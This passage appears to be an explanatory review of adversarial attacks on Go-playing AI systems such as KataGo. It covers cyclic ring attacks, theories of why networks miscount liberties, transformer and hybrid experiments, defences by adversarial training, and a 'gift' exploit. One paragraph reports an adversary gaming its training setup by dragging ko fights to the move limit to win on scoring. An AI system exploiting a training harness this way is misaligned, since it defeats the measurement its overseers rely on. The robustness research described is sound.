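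In another reply, a commenter hypothesized that the training games were to blame. There are two simple ways to count a group's liberties. The exact method counts every empty point next to the group once. The other adds up the points stone by stone along the group, without tracking which ones it has already counted. The second method is easier to compute, and the difference matters mainly when a large group loops back on itself, which rarely happens in normal games. A program could therefore learn the wrong method and almost never lose a game because of it.

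The attack may also be evidence that people and programs share some concepts. The adversary learned without human games, but Pelrine could recognize its plan, describe it in ordinary Go terms and use it himself. The adversary could instead have won through many slightly odd moves that no human could summarize as a strategy.

KataGo must have learned much about which groups are alive, because it could not play so well if it often misjudged this. But it had not learned the general rule that a surrounded group needs two eyes to live. A human who knows this rule can apply it to a ring-shaped group even if they have never seen one before.

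### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The post's writer described two possible worlds. In one, KataGo has almost the right concepts, with one or two bugs that further training could remove. In the other, it has so many hidden errors that a new adversary can always find another exploit. To distinguish them, researchers would have to train KataGo against the known attack, freeze it and attack it again, preferably several times. If each new attack required much more computation than the last, and eventually even a search as large as KataGo's own training failed, this would support the view that the attack had exposed an isolated defect. If new attacks remained cheap and exploited different mistakes, the problem would be much broader. (Researchers have since repeatedly attacked retrained versions of KataGo.)

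A retrained program could stop losing to the original adversary without having learned the concept. To check, researchers could train it on some kinds of ring and test it on others, with different sizes, locations and surrounding fights. It should judge the new rings correctly if it has learned the general rule, but would keep making mistakes if it has only learned to recognize the examples.

Ke's claim would be much easier to check. A player could announce a match of, say, 20 games against a named KataGo network with a fixed number of visits, give it nine stones and publish every game. Winning all 20 would show with 95% confidence that the player's true win rate was above about 83%. It would also rule out general strength as the explanation, since nobody could beat a top program through normal play after giving it nine stones.

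None of these tests would address the objection that people needed a machine to find the weakness. To do that, human players would have to find a new one without studying an adversary's games. Players already knew of other weaknesses in Go programs, such as misread ladders and a complicated opening called the Flying Dagger. But Wang says those weaknesses no longer give consistent wins against top programs because developers have created countermeasures. To his team's knowledge, the cyclic attack was the first to beat such programs consistently at high levels of search without repeating a fixed sequence of moves.

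## 2023–2025: why Go programs misjudge ring-shaped groups

Different teams trained KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, yet all four misjudge ring-shaped groups. Their networks consist mostly of convolutions and they all learned by self-play, either of which could explain the error. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang wrote that his team was still asking which was responsible. David Wu, KataGo's author, gave an explanation there that starts with the convolutions.

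### Counting liberties from neighbour to neighbour

Wu compares a convolutional network to a game of telephone, since each layer can pass information only from a point to its neighbours. The layers don't share weights, so the network has to learn separately each step that carries information across the board.

To judge a capturing race, the network must estimate how many liberties a large group has. Wu suggests that it learns to pass running totals along the group's stones. If a stone with one liberty of its own receives a total of three from the east, it passes four to the west. Totals also travel in the opposite direction, so for each stone the network can add the totals arriving from every side to the stone's own liberties.

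Passing liberty totals from stone to stone works for a group shaped like a tree, where only one path connects any two stones, so every liberty reaches every stone exactly once. In a ring, the totals keep going round, and the network counts the same liberties again on each lap.

In an invented example, 20 stones form a ring, and each stone has one liberty that touches no other stone. Let $L_k$ be the total that has arrived at a stone from the left after $k$ layers. Each layer adds one more stone's liberty, so

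$$L_k = L_{k-1} + 1, \qquad L_0 = 0, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad L_k = k$$

After $k$ layers, the network has added $k$ liberties from the stones to the left of a given stone and $k$ from those to the right. With the stone's own liberty, the count is $2k + 1$. If an enemy stone replaces one of the ring's 20 stones, the other 19 form a chain with two ends, and the network has no liberties to add from beyond them.

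| Layers | Count at any stone in the ring | Count at the middle of the chain | Count at an end of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| 9 | 19 | 19 | 10 |
| 10 | 21 | 19 | 11 |
| 18 | 37 | 19 | 19 |
| 40 | 81 | 19 | 19 |
| True number | 20 | 19 | 19 |

The chain's liberty count settles at the correct number, but the ring's count passes the correct number, 20, at the tenth layer and reaches 81 after 40 layers. If the stones surrounding the ring have 30 liberties, the ring is losing the capturing race, but a network that counts 81 will rate the ring as safe and play elsewhere.

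The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked has 40 blocks of layers, which would be enough for running totals to travel round a ring of this size. A real network would count less exactly than the one in the example, but its error should also make a ring look much safer than it is. This fits KataGo's confidence of over 99% that it will win games it is about to lose.

To count correctly, the network would have to track which liberties each total already includes, and this takes more capacity and is harder to learn. Wu argues that small rings cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape. The stones around a single-point eye form a small ring that appears constantly in training, and the network has to recognize it anyway to tell whether a group has two eyes.

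### Why ordinary training leaves the error in place

Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. He says a notable case comes up among top professionals only every few years and usually makes the Go news.

Even if only 0.1% of KataGo's roughly 57 million training games contained rings, that would be 57,000 games, so the network has probably seen many of them. But its capacity is limited, and training tends to use it where it improves predictions most. If an exact method for judging rings would correct the predicted winner in one game in 2,000, but would take up capacity the network now needs to predict the winner correctly in one game in 1,000, training would favour the faulty method. Longer training would not change this, because the proportions would stay the same.

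Wu was more than 70% confident that this combination of convolutions and scarce data was the main reason for the problem, even if he had some details wrong. He had some evidence that scarcity mattered, because KataGo's judgement of many rings changed sharply within two months after he added a small share of them to its training. He had no idea whether a transformer, the main alternative to a convolutional network, would do better, and knew of nobody who had tried one in Go.

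### Breaking the ring

The LessWrong poster doubted that double-counting fully explained the error, because KataGo correctly solves simpler problems with inside liberties. Wu replied that this supports his account, since KataGo handles inside liberties when there is no large ring and fails when there is one, so the ring must make the difference.

He had also tested this by editing positions. In one version, a group surrounds an enemy group and links back to itself, and KataGo misjudges the position. In two others, the inner group is just as firmly surrounded, but enemy stones cut through the outer group so that it no longer forms a ring, and KataGo judges the position correctly. It made no difference whether most of the outer group's liberties were outside or shared with the inner group.

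Wang and colleagues made even smaller edits, changing the colour of one stone or two neighbouring stones, or moving one stone by a single space. These edits completed or broke a ring without changing the best move, the liberty counts or the life or death of any group, and they changed the score by at most one point. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the original and edited positions completely differently, which is hard to explain unless the ring itself causes the error.

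Other observations fit this explanation less well. In some of the games it lost, the adversary had built a ring with one stone missing, and the team thinks KataGo probably treats such a group as a ring too. This may be compatible with Wu's edits, in which enemy stones cut the ring permanently. A player can still fill an empty gap, so the network may pass its totals across a gap it predicts will be filled.

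KataGo's liberty inputs are a bigger problem for the idea that the network overcounts a ring's liberties. Ordinary code marks the stones that have one, two or three liberties, so the marks are correct for rings too. They help with an older weakness of Go programs, which occasionally overlooked that a player could capture a very large group within a move or two. If the network relied fully on the marks, its estimate should change when a ring is down to three liberties, but in many games it changes only one move before the capture. The network may give more weight to its own inflated count than to the marks, or something else may also lead it to rate such groups as safe.

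KataGo also misjudges some large groups that aren't rings. The attack that the adversary used before the cyclic one captured large groups that were usually not rings, but it rarely worked when KataGo searched deeply. The network therefore seems to misjudge large groups in several ways, and search is least able to correct its errors about rings.

### Where the difference appears inside the network

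Wang and colleagues also used their edited positions to look for the source of the error inside KataGo. Each layer of the network produces 256 grids of numbers, called channels, each with one number for every point on the board. If a channel's numbers differ greatly between a position with a ring and a nearly identical one without it, that channel may be involved in the misjudgement.

The team used three main pairs of positions. It built one by hand, took one from a game that a team member had played against KataGo, and based one on a game by the adversary. The ring was dead in the first two pairs and alive in the third. In a fourth pair, used as a control, the ring was already broken in both positions, and moving a stone did not affect it.

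At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the entire board between the game position with the ring and the same position with the ring broken. The same channels stood out in the hand-built pair. They differed less when the ring was alive and showed nothing unusual in the control pair, so they were responding to the ring rather than to any small change on the board.

A second comparison ran nine versions of KataGo on one position. The two newest had trained on some positions with rings. Their activations were close to those of the attacked version up to about layer 11, then gradually diverged, and differed markedly from about layer 21. At layer 26, the newest version differed from the attacked one most clearly in the same few channels.

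These results fit Wu's account, since a convolutional network would need many layers to pass liberty totals around a large ring. But almost any judgement that depends on the whole board would also form in the later layers, so the results only weakly support the specific idea of double-counting.

Wang and colleagues point out that the mistake may begin before the channels at layer 26, because the networks already differ several layers earlier. A difference that covers the entire board could even be a result of the mistake, if the channel carries the network's estimate of who is winning. They suggest making targeted changes to the channels. If this made KataGo evaluate rings correctly without affecting its other judgements, it would be much stronger evidence that the channels cause the error.

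### A Go program without convolutions

A more direct test of Wu's account is to replace the convolutions. Tseng and colleagues did so with a vision transformer, a type of network that researchers developed for images. It divides its input into parts and lets all of them exchange information in every layer. If $v_j$ is the information from part $j$, then part $i$ receives

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

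The weights $a_{ij}$ add up to 1 for each $i$ and depend on what the network has computed about the parts so far. Parts can exchange information at any distance. If the network had already identified which empty points touched a ring, a single layer could include each of them once, without passing totals from stone to stone.

The team trained a 16-layer transformer from scratch with a recipe similar to KataGo's. It learned only from games against itself, so it could not have copied the mistakes of convolutional programs, as other researchers' Go transformers might have when they were trained on those programs' games.

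Training took the equivalent of 563 days on one V100 processor, less than 4% of the computation used to train KataGo. The transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional network and played worse with the same computation per move, so it needed a lot of search to play well. The project's page *Vision transformer* gives it an estimated rating of 3,877 at 32,768 visits, comparable to the strongest human professionals. It also ranked among the top players on KGS and beat several KataGo bots there.

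Two professionals played the program at 65,536 visits. It beat Yilun Yang, a 7 dan, by 12 points. Ryan Li, a 4 dan, won his first game after the program fell behind in the Flying Dagger, a complicated opening that had troubled earlier Go programs. Li agreed to avoid that opening in the rematch, and the program won by 4 points. Three games are too few to establish its exact strength, but together with the other results they make it hard to dismiss the program as weak.

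Tseng and colleagues then tested the transformer against cyclic attacks. The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games when the transformer used 512 visits. After the team trained it further against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of its games even when the transformer used 65,536 visits.

The 2.5% is similar to the adversary's success rate against ELF OpenGo, although the transformer was well below its full strength at 512 visits. Eight games on the project's page, chosen to include four wins and four losses, suggest how an adversary that loses to amateurs can win at all. The adversary finished 261.5 to 337.5 points behind in its losses and 86.5 to 130.5 points ahead in its wins. None of the games was close, as one would expect if the result depended entirely on whether the adversary captured the ring.

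The retrained adversary tends to fill the board, leaving little open space and building only a small group inside the ring. In one game, it had formed that group by move 49, and the transformer completed a ring around it at move 248. Seven moves later, the transformer captured the inner group, which would normally remove the danger. But the adversary built another group in the empty space. By move 283 the transformer could no longer save the ring, which it lost at move 335.

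Retraining the adversary took the equivalent of about 409 processor days, nearly three quarters as much as training the transformer. That was a lot of computation for attacking a program with so little training. Kellin Pelrine, a human player who had already beaten KataGo with a cyclic attack, also used one to beat the transformer at 65,536 visits. He gave his surrounding stones many liberties so that the program would have to recognize the danger early to save its ring.

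### What the transformer result rules out

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutions do not cause the cyclic vulnerability. The experiment shows at least that a Go program can have the weakness without them. It also counts against the idea that distance alone explains the weakness. The transformer misjudged rings even on 11 × 11 boards, although any two points can exchange information in one layer of its network.

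Wu could still be right about KataGo despite this experiment. Two networks can make the same mistake for different reasons, and a transformer can also learn to pass totals between neighbours, since it doesn't have to use its longer reach. Before it can count a ring's liberties in one step, it has to identify which stones belong to the ring. The most obvious way is to follow the connections from stone to stone, and a transformer that did this could learn the same faulty count. In the invented example, 16 layers would be enough for it to count 33 liberties instead of 20.

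Replacing the convolutions was not enough to make the network learn the right rule. Tseng and colleagues allow that a much deeper transformer or some other architecture might succeed, but if not, they think the likely cause is self-play or deep learning in general. A program that plays only an equally strong copy of itself has little reason to explore unusual strategies, and may settle on a way of judging groups that works for the games the two copies happen to play.

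The loss to Li is only one game, but it offers a little support for blaming the training. The Flying Dagger opening has nothing to do with rings, yet the transformer played it badly, as earlier convolutional programs had. KataGo's developers had dealt with the problem by adding examples of the opening to its training. The transformer never received those examples, and here too a different architecture did not make up for their absence.

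### A hybrid network trained on human games

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* that architecture still makes a difference. (This Wu is not KataGo's author.) Their main network for the full board has seven convolutional blocks and three transformer blocks, arranged so that it alternates between local and long-range processing. They compared it with a network of ten convolutional blocks.

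To save computation, the researchers trained both networks on a million games between strong human players instead of using self-play. They then gave each network positions from 24 of the cyclic adversary's games against KataGo and had it predict who would own each point at the end, with 1 for Black and −1 for White. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid.

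A network that predicted 0 for every point, indicating complete uncertainty, would have an error of 1. The convolutional network's error was much higher, at 2.58, and the hybrid's was slightly higher, at 1.07. The hybrid may still have predicted many rings correctly and others completely wrongly. A fully confident wrong prediction has an error of 4, so a network that was always certain would match the hybrid's error if it was wrong about 27% of the time, and the convolutional network's if it was wrong about 65% of the time.

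Those figures are close to the results when the networks played on from the same positions against the adversary. Each position already contained a ring, and the network had to find the right moves to save it. Over 720 games, the attack succeeded 70.44% of the time against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the hybrid. The difference is large, but the games started from only 24 positions, with 30 games from each, so they are less informative than 720 games from different positions.

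The hybrid also did better with ladders, which can run across the whole board. The researchers froze both networks and trained a small additional output to predict from each network's internal information whether the threatened stones would escape. The predictions were right in 80.01% of cases for the hybrid and 59.15% for the convolutional network. Long-range connections seem to make some distant relationships easier to learn, but they don't guarantee that a network will learn them.

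Replacing every convolution was less successful. On a 9 × 9 board, where Ju and colleagues did train by self-play, a network made only of transformer blocks won 39.85% of its games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 54.60% for an entirely convolutional network and 60.80% for the best hybrid. So the pure transformer that Tseng and colleagues attacked may not have been the most promising alternative to KataGo's design.

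The table compares the four networks. The percentages come from very different tests, so they do not rank the networks by robustness.

| Network | Learned from | Cyclic attack's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo (convolutions) | Self-play | 97.3% at 4,096 visits |
| Transformer of Tseng and colleagues | Self-play | 2.5% for the original adversary at 512 visits, 78% for the retrained one at 65,536 |
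| Convolutional network of Ju and colleagues | Human games | 70.44%, starting with a ring on the board |
| Hybrid of Ju and colleagues | Human games | 23.91%, starting with a ring on the board |

The hybrid faced only an adversary that had trained against KataGo. The transformer also looked fairly safe against that adversary until researchers retrained the adversary against it. To test the hybrid design fairly, researchers would need to train it by self-play to KataGo's strength and then train a new adversary against it.

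The convolutional network never played against itself during training, yet it misjudged rings badly, which also weakens the case for blaming self-play alone. It was much weaker than KataGo, and poor play in general may explain some of its losses, but its ownership predictions show the same kind of error. Large rings are rare in human games too, so this network also had few examples to learn from.

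### How the causes may combine

In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter suggested that the network's design and its training could both be to blame. He imagined a network that cannot learn to recognize rings in general. It could still learn to treat rings as dangerous in the corner where an opponent keeps building them, but it would unlearn this once the opponent switched to another corner, and the cycle would repeat indefinitely. Avoiding rings everywhere would not solve the problem, because the network would have to give up too many good moves.

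The commenter was thinking of convolutional networks, but the same argument applies to any network for which the right rule is hard to learn, and that seems to include the transformer. A convolutional design may make the rule even harder to learn, which would explain why the hybrid did better than the purely convolutional network on the same human games.

Self-play may also teach the network the wrong lesson even when a large ring does appear. Suppose Black has a ring that White could capture. White is a copy of the same network, so it also evaluates the ring as safe and plays elsewhere. The ring survives to the end of the game, Black scores points for it, and the result confirms the network's mistaken estimate. A human opponent who understood the position would capture the ring, and the result would then correct that estimate.

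On this view, a program needs to see more rings and face opponents who will capture them. Whether it then learns the general rule depends on how hard that is compared with alternatives such as memorizing the rings in its training. A program that memorizes those rings will judge them correctly but may still misjudge a ring with a different shape or a different group inside.

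## 2022–2026: training KataGo on the positions that beat it

David Wu began training KataGo on more rings in December 2022. He wrote out board positions based on the cyclic adversary's strategy and started some self-play games from them instead of from an empty board. Tseng and colleagues call this method positional adversarial training. At first, these games made up 0.08% of the total. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged and those positions were added.

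### Why so few games can help

KataGo trains on these positions by playing self-play games that start from them. Training is otherwise the same as in any other self-play game, and the network is not given the right answers.

The starting point matters because ordinary games can reinforce the network's misjudgement of rings. If a game starts a few moves before a player can capture the ring, even a modest search should find the capture. One copy then captures the ring and wins, and the value head learns that the ring was in danger. With this better estimate, the search can detect the danger slightly earlier. Over many games, the correction can spread back to positions where the ring's owner still has time to save it.

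The method takes little compute because it needs only a list of positions, and no adversary has to play during training. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's training run used the equivalent of about 18,400 days on a V100 processor between December 2022 and May 2024. If 0.3% of the games started from the added positions and used as much compute as other games, they took about 55 of those days, compared with 2,223 days to train the original cyclic adversary.

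More than 99% of the games are ordinary self-play, so KataGo keeps practising normal Go. The simulated runner that Gleave and colleagues retrained only against its adversary had no such practice and lost its skill against ordinary opponents. Tseng and colleagues point out that robustness and ordinary skill don't fundamentally conflict in Go, since a program that judges rings correctly is better at the game. But the remaining games, less than 1% of the total, may be too few to make the network learn an exact rule for rings.

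The original adversary soon stopped working. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website, reports that a network from May 2023, even without search, beat it in 1,882 of 2,000 games, cutting the adversary's win rate from 100% to 5.9%. Tseng and colleagues report that the defended network they tested never lost to it.

### New rings against the defended networks

KataGo could defend itself against an adversary that no longer learned, so Wang and colleagues resumed the adversary's training, this time against the May 2023 network. After another 168 million training steps, the adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) against KataGo with 4,096 visits. With 100,000 visits, KataGo lost 7 of 40 games (17.5%). Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, about 7% to 33%. The adversary still used a cyclic attack, but it now built the ring at the middle of one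 side of the board instead of in a corner.

During the second half of 2023, Tseng and colleagues continued training this adversary against successive new KataGo networks, so they named the result the continuous adversary. Their main target was the strongest network of December 2023, which had received more than twice as much adversarial training as the May network. The continuous adversary won 65% of games when that network used 4,096 visits and 27% when it used 65,536.

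The continuous adversary nearly always built the same shape inside the ring. The team suspects that it specialized this way because KataGo's training had made other versions of the attack less reliable. In February 2024, Wu added positions from its games to KataGo's training, along with positions from a different attack the team had found. The continuous adversary's win rate then dropped substantially, and faster than the original adversary's had after the first positions were added.

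The team then attacked a network from May 2024 by taking the adversary trained against the May 2023 network and training it further against the new one. The adversary learned to build a larger, oblong ring, and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

The table lists the training compute for each cyclic attack, in days on one V100. Each total includes all the earlier training that the adversary was built on.

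| Victim | Adversary's win rate | New training | Total training | Total as a share of the victim's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 47% at 4,096 visits, 17.5% at 100,000 | 1,155 | 3,378 | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 1,098 | 4,476 | 13% |
| May 2024 | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 293 | 3,671 | 9% |

The last attack needed only 293 days of new training, less than 1% of the amount used to train its victim. An attacker who keeps an old adversary doesn't have to rediscover rings and only needs to find one that the new network misjudges. The win rates don't directly compare the networks because the adversaries differ, but they give no sign that five more months of training and the new positions had made KataGo safer against a new attack.

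The defence made KataGo somewhat harder to beat. The original adversary won 72% of games against the undefended KataGo even when KataGo used ten million visits, while none of the later adversaries won that often against the defended versions, even at only 65,536 visits. The attacks also come close to the experiment suggested earlier, in which a program trains on some kinds of ring and then faces others. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had trained on and similar ones, then lost to a larger one. It seems to have learned a growing collection of examples rather than a general rule about when rings live.

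Wu describes the problem similarly in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited podcast interview. He says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the issue is still unsolved as a fundamental research problem. The interview is undated, but the host refers to the original research as a year or two old, so Wu may have said this well before 2026.

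His explanation is that capturing races vary in too many ways. The groups can have different numbers of liberties, some of them shared, and eyes of different sizes. The race may also involve a ko or a third or fourth group. Five such features with six possible values each would give 7,776 combinations, before counting the size and location of the ring. Adding examples by hand covers most of the common combinations, but an adversary needs to find only one that is missing.

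### Pelrine tries again

Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten the undefended KataGo by hand, also learned both new cyclic attacks and played them against the December 2023 network. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, reports that he needed more than 20 attempts to win with the continuous adversary's version against KataGo at 512 visits.

In many of the failed games, KataGo responded to the danger just in time. Pelrine got around this by disguising the last step. At move 277 of the game he won, he threatened to cut off some stones attached to the ring, which would have been a natural move even if he had not been trying to capture the ring. The move also filled some of the ring's liberties. KataGo apparently calculated that connecting the stones would lose everything, so it played elsewhere and let him capture them. It still had one chance to save the ring by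 capturing part of the group inside, but it played elsewhere again.

He found the attack with the larger ring easier, winning on his third attempt against the same network with 4,096 visits. The team had developed this newer attack against a network with more adversarial training, so not every round of defence made the next attack harder for a person to copy.

### The gift attack

All of these adversaries had inherited the cyclic attack, so it is unsurprising that they found more rings. To encourage a different attack, Tseng and colleagues started another adversary from a point early in the original adversary's training, before it had learned to use rings. They trained it against the December 2023 network, which used 4 visits at first and 512 by the end.

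For a while, this adversary learned to exploit the training setup instead of KataGo. It kept ko fights going until a game reached the 900-move limit, when the program scored the board as it stood. This let it win games it would have lost if play had continued. At one stage, such games made up 59% of the total. The team first counted them as losses, which reduced the share to 22%, and then penalized them more heavily than any normal loss, which reduced it to zero.

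The finished adversary won 91% of its games against KataGo with 512 visits, eight times the search that the team thinks this network needs to be superhuman. Training the adversary took 1,865 days in total, 6% of the total for that network. The adversary wins when KataGo needlessly gives it two stones, which brings a dead group back to life, so it doesn't need a ring.

In the simplest version of this trick, three points, *a*, *b* and *c*, lie in a row. KataGo plays White and has a stone on *b*. Black occupies all the other points next to *a* and *b*, and White occupies all the other points next to *c*.

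| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gift | empty | White | empty |
| White plays *a* | White | White | empty |
| Black plays *c* and captures two stones | empty | empty | Black |
| If White retook the Black stone by playing *b* | empty | White | empty |

White's move at *a* creates a two-stone group whose only liberty is *c*. Black plays there and captures both stones. Black's new stone has one liberty, at *b*, and White would like to capture it by playing there. But the last row of the table is identical to the first, so if nothing else on the board has changed, positional superko forbids the move.

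White therefore has to play somewhere else. Black then plays *b*, which connects to the stone on *c* and turns *a* into an eye. If Black's group already had one eye, it now has two and can't die. White could have prevented this by playing *c* instead of *a* to connect the stone on *b* to White's other stones.

Situational superko would allow White to retake the stone, because it was White's turn in the earlier position and would now be Black's. Even then, White would have gained nothing from the exchange. White can also get around the ban by first making a threat elsewhere. If Black answers it, retaking the stone no longer repeats a position, because the board has changed. The attack therefore works best when White has few threats.

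The adversary uses this in the website's first sample game. KataGo, playing White, estimates its winning chances at 98% by move 24. Black invades White's territory, notably at moves 117 and 127, with stones that correct play would eventually capture. KataGo first offers two stones at move 206 and does so repeatedly afterwards. The early offers do little harm because no large group depends on them.

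After move 263, Black has one eye at the top of the board, so another mistake by KataGo there would save the whole group. KataGo makes that mistake at move 344. Black captures the two stones at move 345, the superko rule prevents KataGo from taking one back, and Black completes the second eye at move 347. KataGo still seems to be ahead, but at move 366 it makes the same mistake on the left side. Black eventually wins by 10.5 points.

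Tseng and colleagues find this strange because KataGo trained with superko rules, and its input marks moves that superko forbids. One possible explanation is that these marks cover only the current position. When KataGo offers the gift, retaking the stone is still two moves away, so the network has to predict the ban without them. KataGo also trains under several rule sets, and the gift may do it little harm under those that allow it to retake the stone. Neither point explains why KataGo offers the gift at all.

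Tseng and colleagues report that searching with many visits weakens this attack more than it weakens the cyclic attacks. The second eye appears only three moves after the gift, so a search that follows this line soon reaches a position where the network can recognize what has happened.

Pelrine managed to copy the attack only when KataGo used a single visit. At 256 and 512 visits, he could set up the position, but KataGo never offered the gift. The team guesses that the rest of the board has to be precisely balanced. If KataGo sees a much more valuable move elsewhere, it plays that move instead, and if it searches the local area too closely, it finds that the gift leads to disaster. A trained adversary can learn to strike this balance, which a person can hardly calculate.

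The adversary also seems to have specialized in beating one network. Wu later found that older versions of KataGo misjudged the same positions, which suggests that the flaw predates the December 2023 network and that the adversary had only learned how to lead that network into it. The gift attack is evidence that KataGo makes mistakes that don't involve rings and that an adversary can find with a moderate amount of compute. But it is less serious than the cyclic weakness, because a user can largely avoid it by letting KataGo search more.

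### Three measures of robustness

Tseng and colleagues propose three measures, which they call human robustness, training-compute robustness and inference-compute robustness.

A program is human-robust if it makes no game-losing mistakes that a person would avoid. The precise definition uses a hypothetical observer who knows everything and may ask a human of ordinary skill to take over some of the program's moves. The program fails if the human would consistently and intentionally achieve a much better result without hindsight. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits, such as a beginner's tendency to capture stones that are already dead.

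A human whom the observer asks to take over at move 200 knows that something is wrong, but this hint hardly matters for these attacks. An amateur can capture the few stones inside a ring, or decline to give two stones away, and Tseng and colleagues say that amateurs can defend correctly virtually 100% of the time. The defended KataGo fails this test by a wide margin.

Training-compute robustness is the cost of training a successful attacker. For a program $\pi$ and a win rate $p$ that the program should exceed,

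$$R_p(\pi) = \min_{\pi'} \bigl\{\text{compute to train } \pi' : \Pr(\pi' \text{ beats } \pi) \ge 1 - p \bigr\}$$

The attacker $\pi'$ may use no more computation per move than $\pi$. An attacker who could see the weights would need no training to reach a 50% win rate, because it could copy the program, and a copy wins half its games against the original. With gray-box access, the attacker could get such a copy by repeating the program's training, so reaching 50% never has to take more computation than that training did.

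Nobody can check every possible attacker, so each successful attack only puts an upper limit on $R_p$. For the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits, the limit at the 50% level is 3,671 days, or 9% of the network's own training. For the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits, the limit is the original adversary's 2,223 days. Tseng and colleagues count this as 10% of KataGo's training, rather than the earlier 14%, because they use a higher estimate of KataGo's total training. The training needed for the known attacks therefore rose in absolute terms, but not as a share of the victim's training.

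Inference-compute robustness measures how quickly a program overcomes an attack as it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly the program improves against a copy of itself whose search is held fixed. By this standard, KataGo does fairly well against the gift attack and poorly against the strongest cyclic attacks.

By a rough calculation, extra search helped KataGo much less against these adversaries than it normally would. According to estimates on KataGo's training website, doubling a network's speed, which lets it search twice as much in the same time, is worth about 150 to 250 Elo points. Going from 4,096 to 65,536 visits takes four doublings, so it should be worth 600 to 1,000 points. Against the adversary with the larger ring, the May 2024 network went from losing 75% of games to losing 56%, a gain of only about 150 points. The December 2023 network gained about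 280 against the continuous adversary. The website's estimate comes from games with hundreds of visits, and extra search probably helps less at these higher levels, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

### KataGo since May 2024

In May 2024, Tseng and colleagues attacked a KataGo network with 18 blocks of layers, which was not the strongest available. KataGo's developers had just released the first network of a larger type, with 28 blocks, but attacking it would have required the team to merge a new version of KataGo into their own modified code.

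KataGo has changed considerably since then. Version 1.16.0, released in April 2025, began recording a new kind of training data for experiments with the network's outputs. In March 2026, the training website added a network from an outside contributor, who had trained it mostly on KataGo's public data using a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights). On 8 April it added a much larger 40-block network, which KataGo also started using for self-play. The notes for version 1.16.5, from May 2026, list bug fixes and better support for Apple computers first.

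The biggest change came in summer 2026, when KataGo released networks based on transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, says the new networks provide significantly stronger analysis at about the same speed, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but it doesn't mention ring-shaped groups. The earlier transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained also lost to a cyclic attack, so the new design alone is no reason to assume the weakness is gone.

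It is unclear whether Wu has added more positions since February 2024. The website's list of updates includes none, but it also omits the additions of December 2022 and February 2024. In one week of July 2026, volunteers contributed about 133,000 training games. If 0.3% of them still start from added positions, KataGo plays about 400 such games a week.

There appears to be no published test of a newly trained adversary against an official KataGo network released after May 2024. The newer networks may well be harder to attack, but nobody seems to have shown this, and the December 2023 and May 2024 networks also looked safe against every adversary trained before them. Ke Jie's undocumented claim that people can still beat the best programs doesn't settle the question.

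KataGo's rating list cannot settle the question either. The website bases its ratings on about two million games and uses a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but these are all KataGo networks, with no adversaries among them.

A proper test would be to freeze one of the 2026 networks and train two adversaries against it, one starting from an existing cyclic attack and the other from an early version that has not yet learned to use rings. This would probably take more than the 293 days of the last attack if the victim is larger, since the adversary has to play many games against it.

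## 2024–2025: nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's defence depended on people to supply the positions. Tseng and colleagues also tested a defence in which an adversary supplies them, which they call iterated adversarial training. The adversary finds an attack, the victim trains against it, and the adversary then looks for an attack on the improved victim. If the number of attacks is limited, repeating this cycle should eventually exhaust them.

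A similar experiment with simulated robots had produced mixed results. *Defending against adversarial policies in reinforcement*, a forum post about an internship project, describes training the runner and the blocker in alternating rounds in You Shall Not Pass. With one adversary, whichever side was training began to win, and the results did not settle until the runner also played the ordinary blocker in half of its games. But a runner that faced five adversaries and the ordinary blocker usually lost. The post suggests that the runner's network, which was no larger than each opponent's, may have been too small to handle six opponents at once. KataGo's network is far larger than its adversary's, so the method was more likely to work in Go.

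### The procedure

The first victim, v0, was the undefended KataGo network from 2022. The first adversary, a0, was the original cyclic adversary. Each round $n$, from 1 to 9, had two phases:

1. The team continued training the previous victim, $v_{n-1}$. In 18% of the training games it played a frozen copy of the latest adversary, $a_{n-1}$, and in the rest it played itself. The phase ended when its win rate against the adversary stopped rising. The result was $v_n$.
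2. The team froze $v_n$ and continued training $a_{n-1}$ against it, raising the victim's visits as the adversary improved. The phase ended when the adversary won most games at a chosen number of visits, or when it had used up its compute budget. The result was $a_n$.

A self-play game provides training data from both players' moves, but a game against the adversary provides data only from the victim's. The 18% of games played against the adversary therefore supplied about 10% of the data. In preliminary tests, KataGo often became much weaker at ordinary Go when self-play supplied 80% of the data or less, and it learned to resist the adversary more slowly when self-play supplied 95% or more.

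Tseng and colleagues devoted a much larger share of games to the attack than KataGo's official training does, because they cared more about robustness than ordinary strength. Their victims also played against the adversary instead of starting from positions where someone had already set up a ring. This is less efficient, since the victim has to play many moves before the critical fight. But the method needs no Go expertise, and the victim faces an opponent that will capture the ring, which a copy of itself might not do.

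The next table shows the training compute for each round, in days on one V100 processor. The fourth column gives the highest number of visits the victim used while the adversary trained against it.

| Round | Victim's training | Adversary's training | Victim's highest visits | Adversary's style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 | Small living group inside the ring |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 | Very large group inside |
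| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 | Smaller ring, closer to the centre |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 | Small inside group at the edge of its own territory |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 | Similar, with a larger ring |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 | Similar to round 5 |
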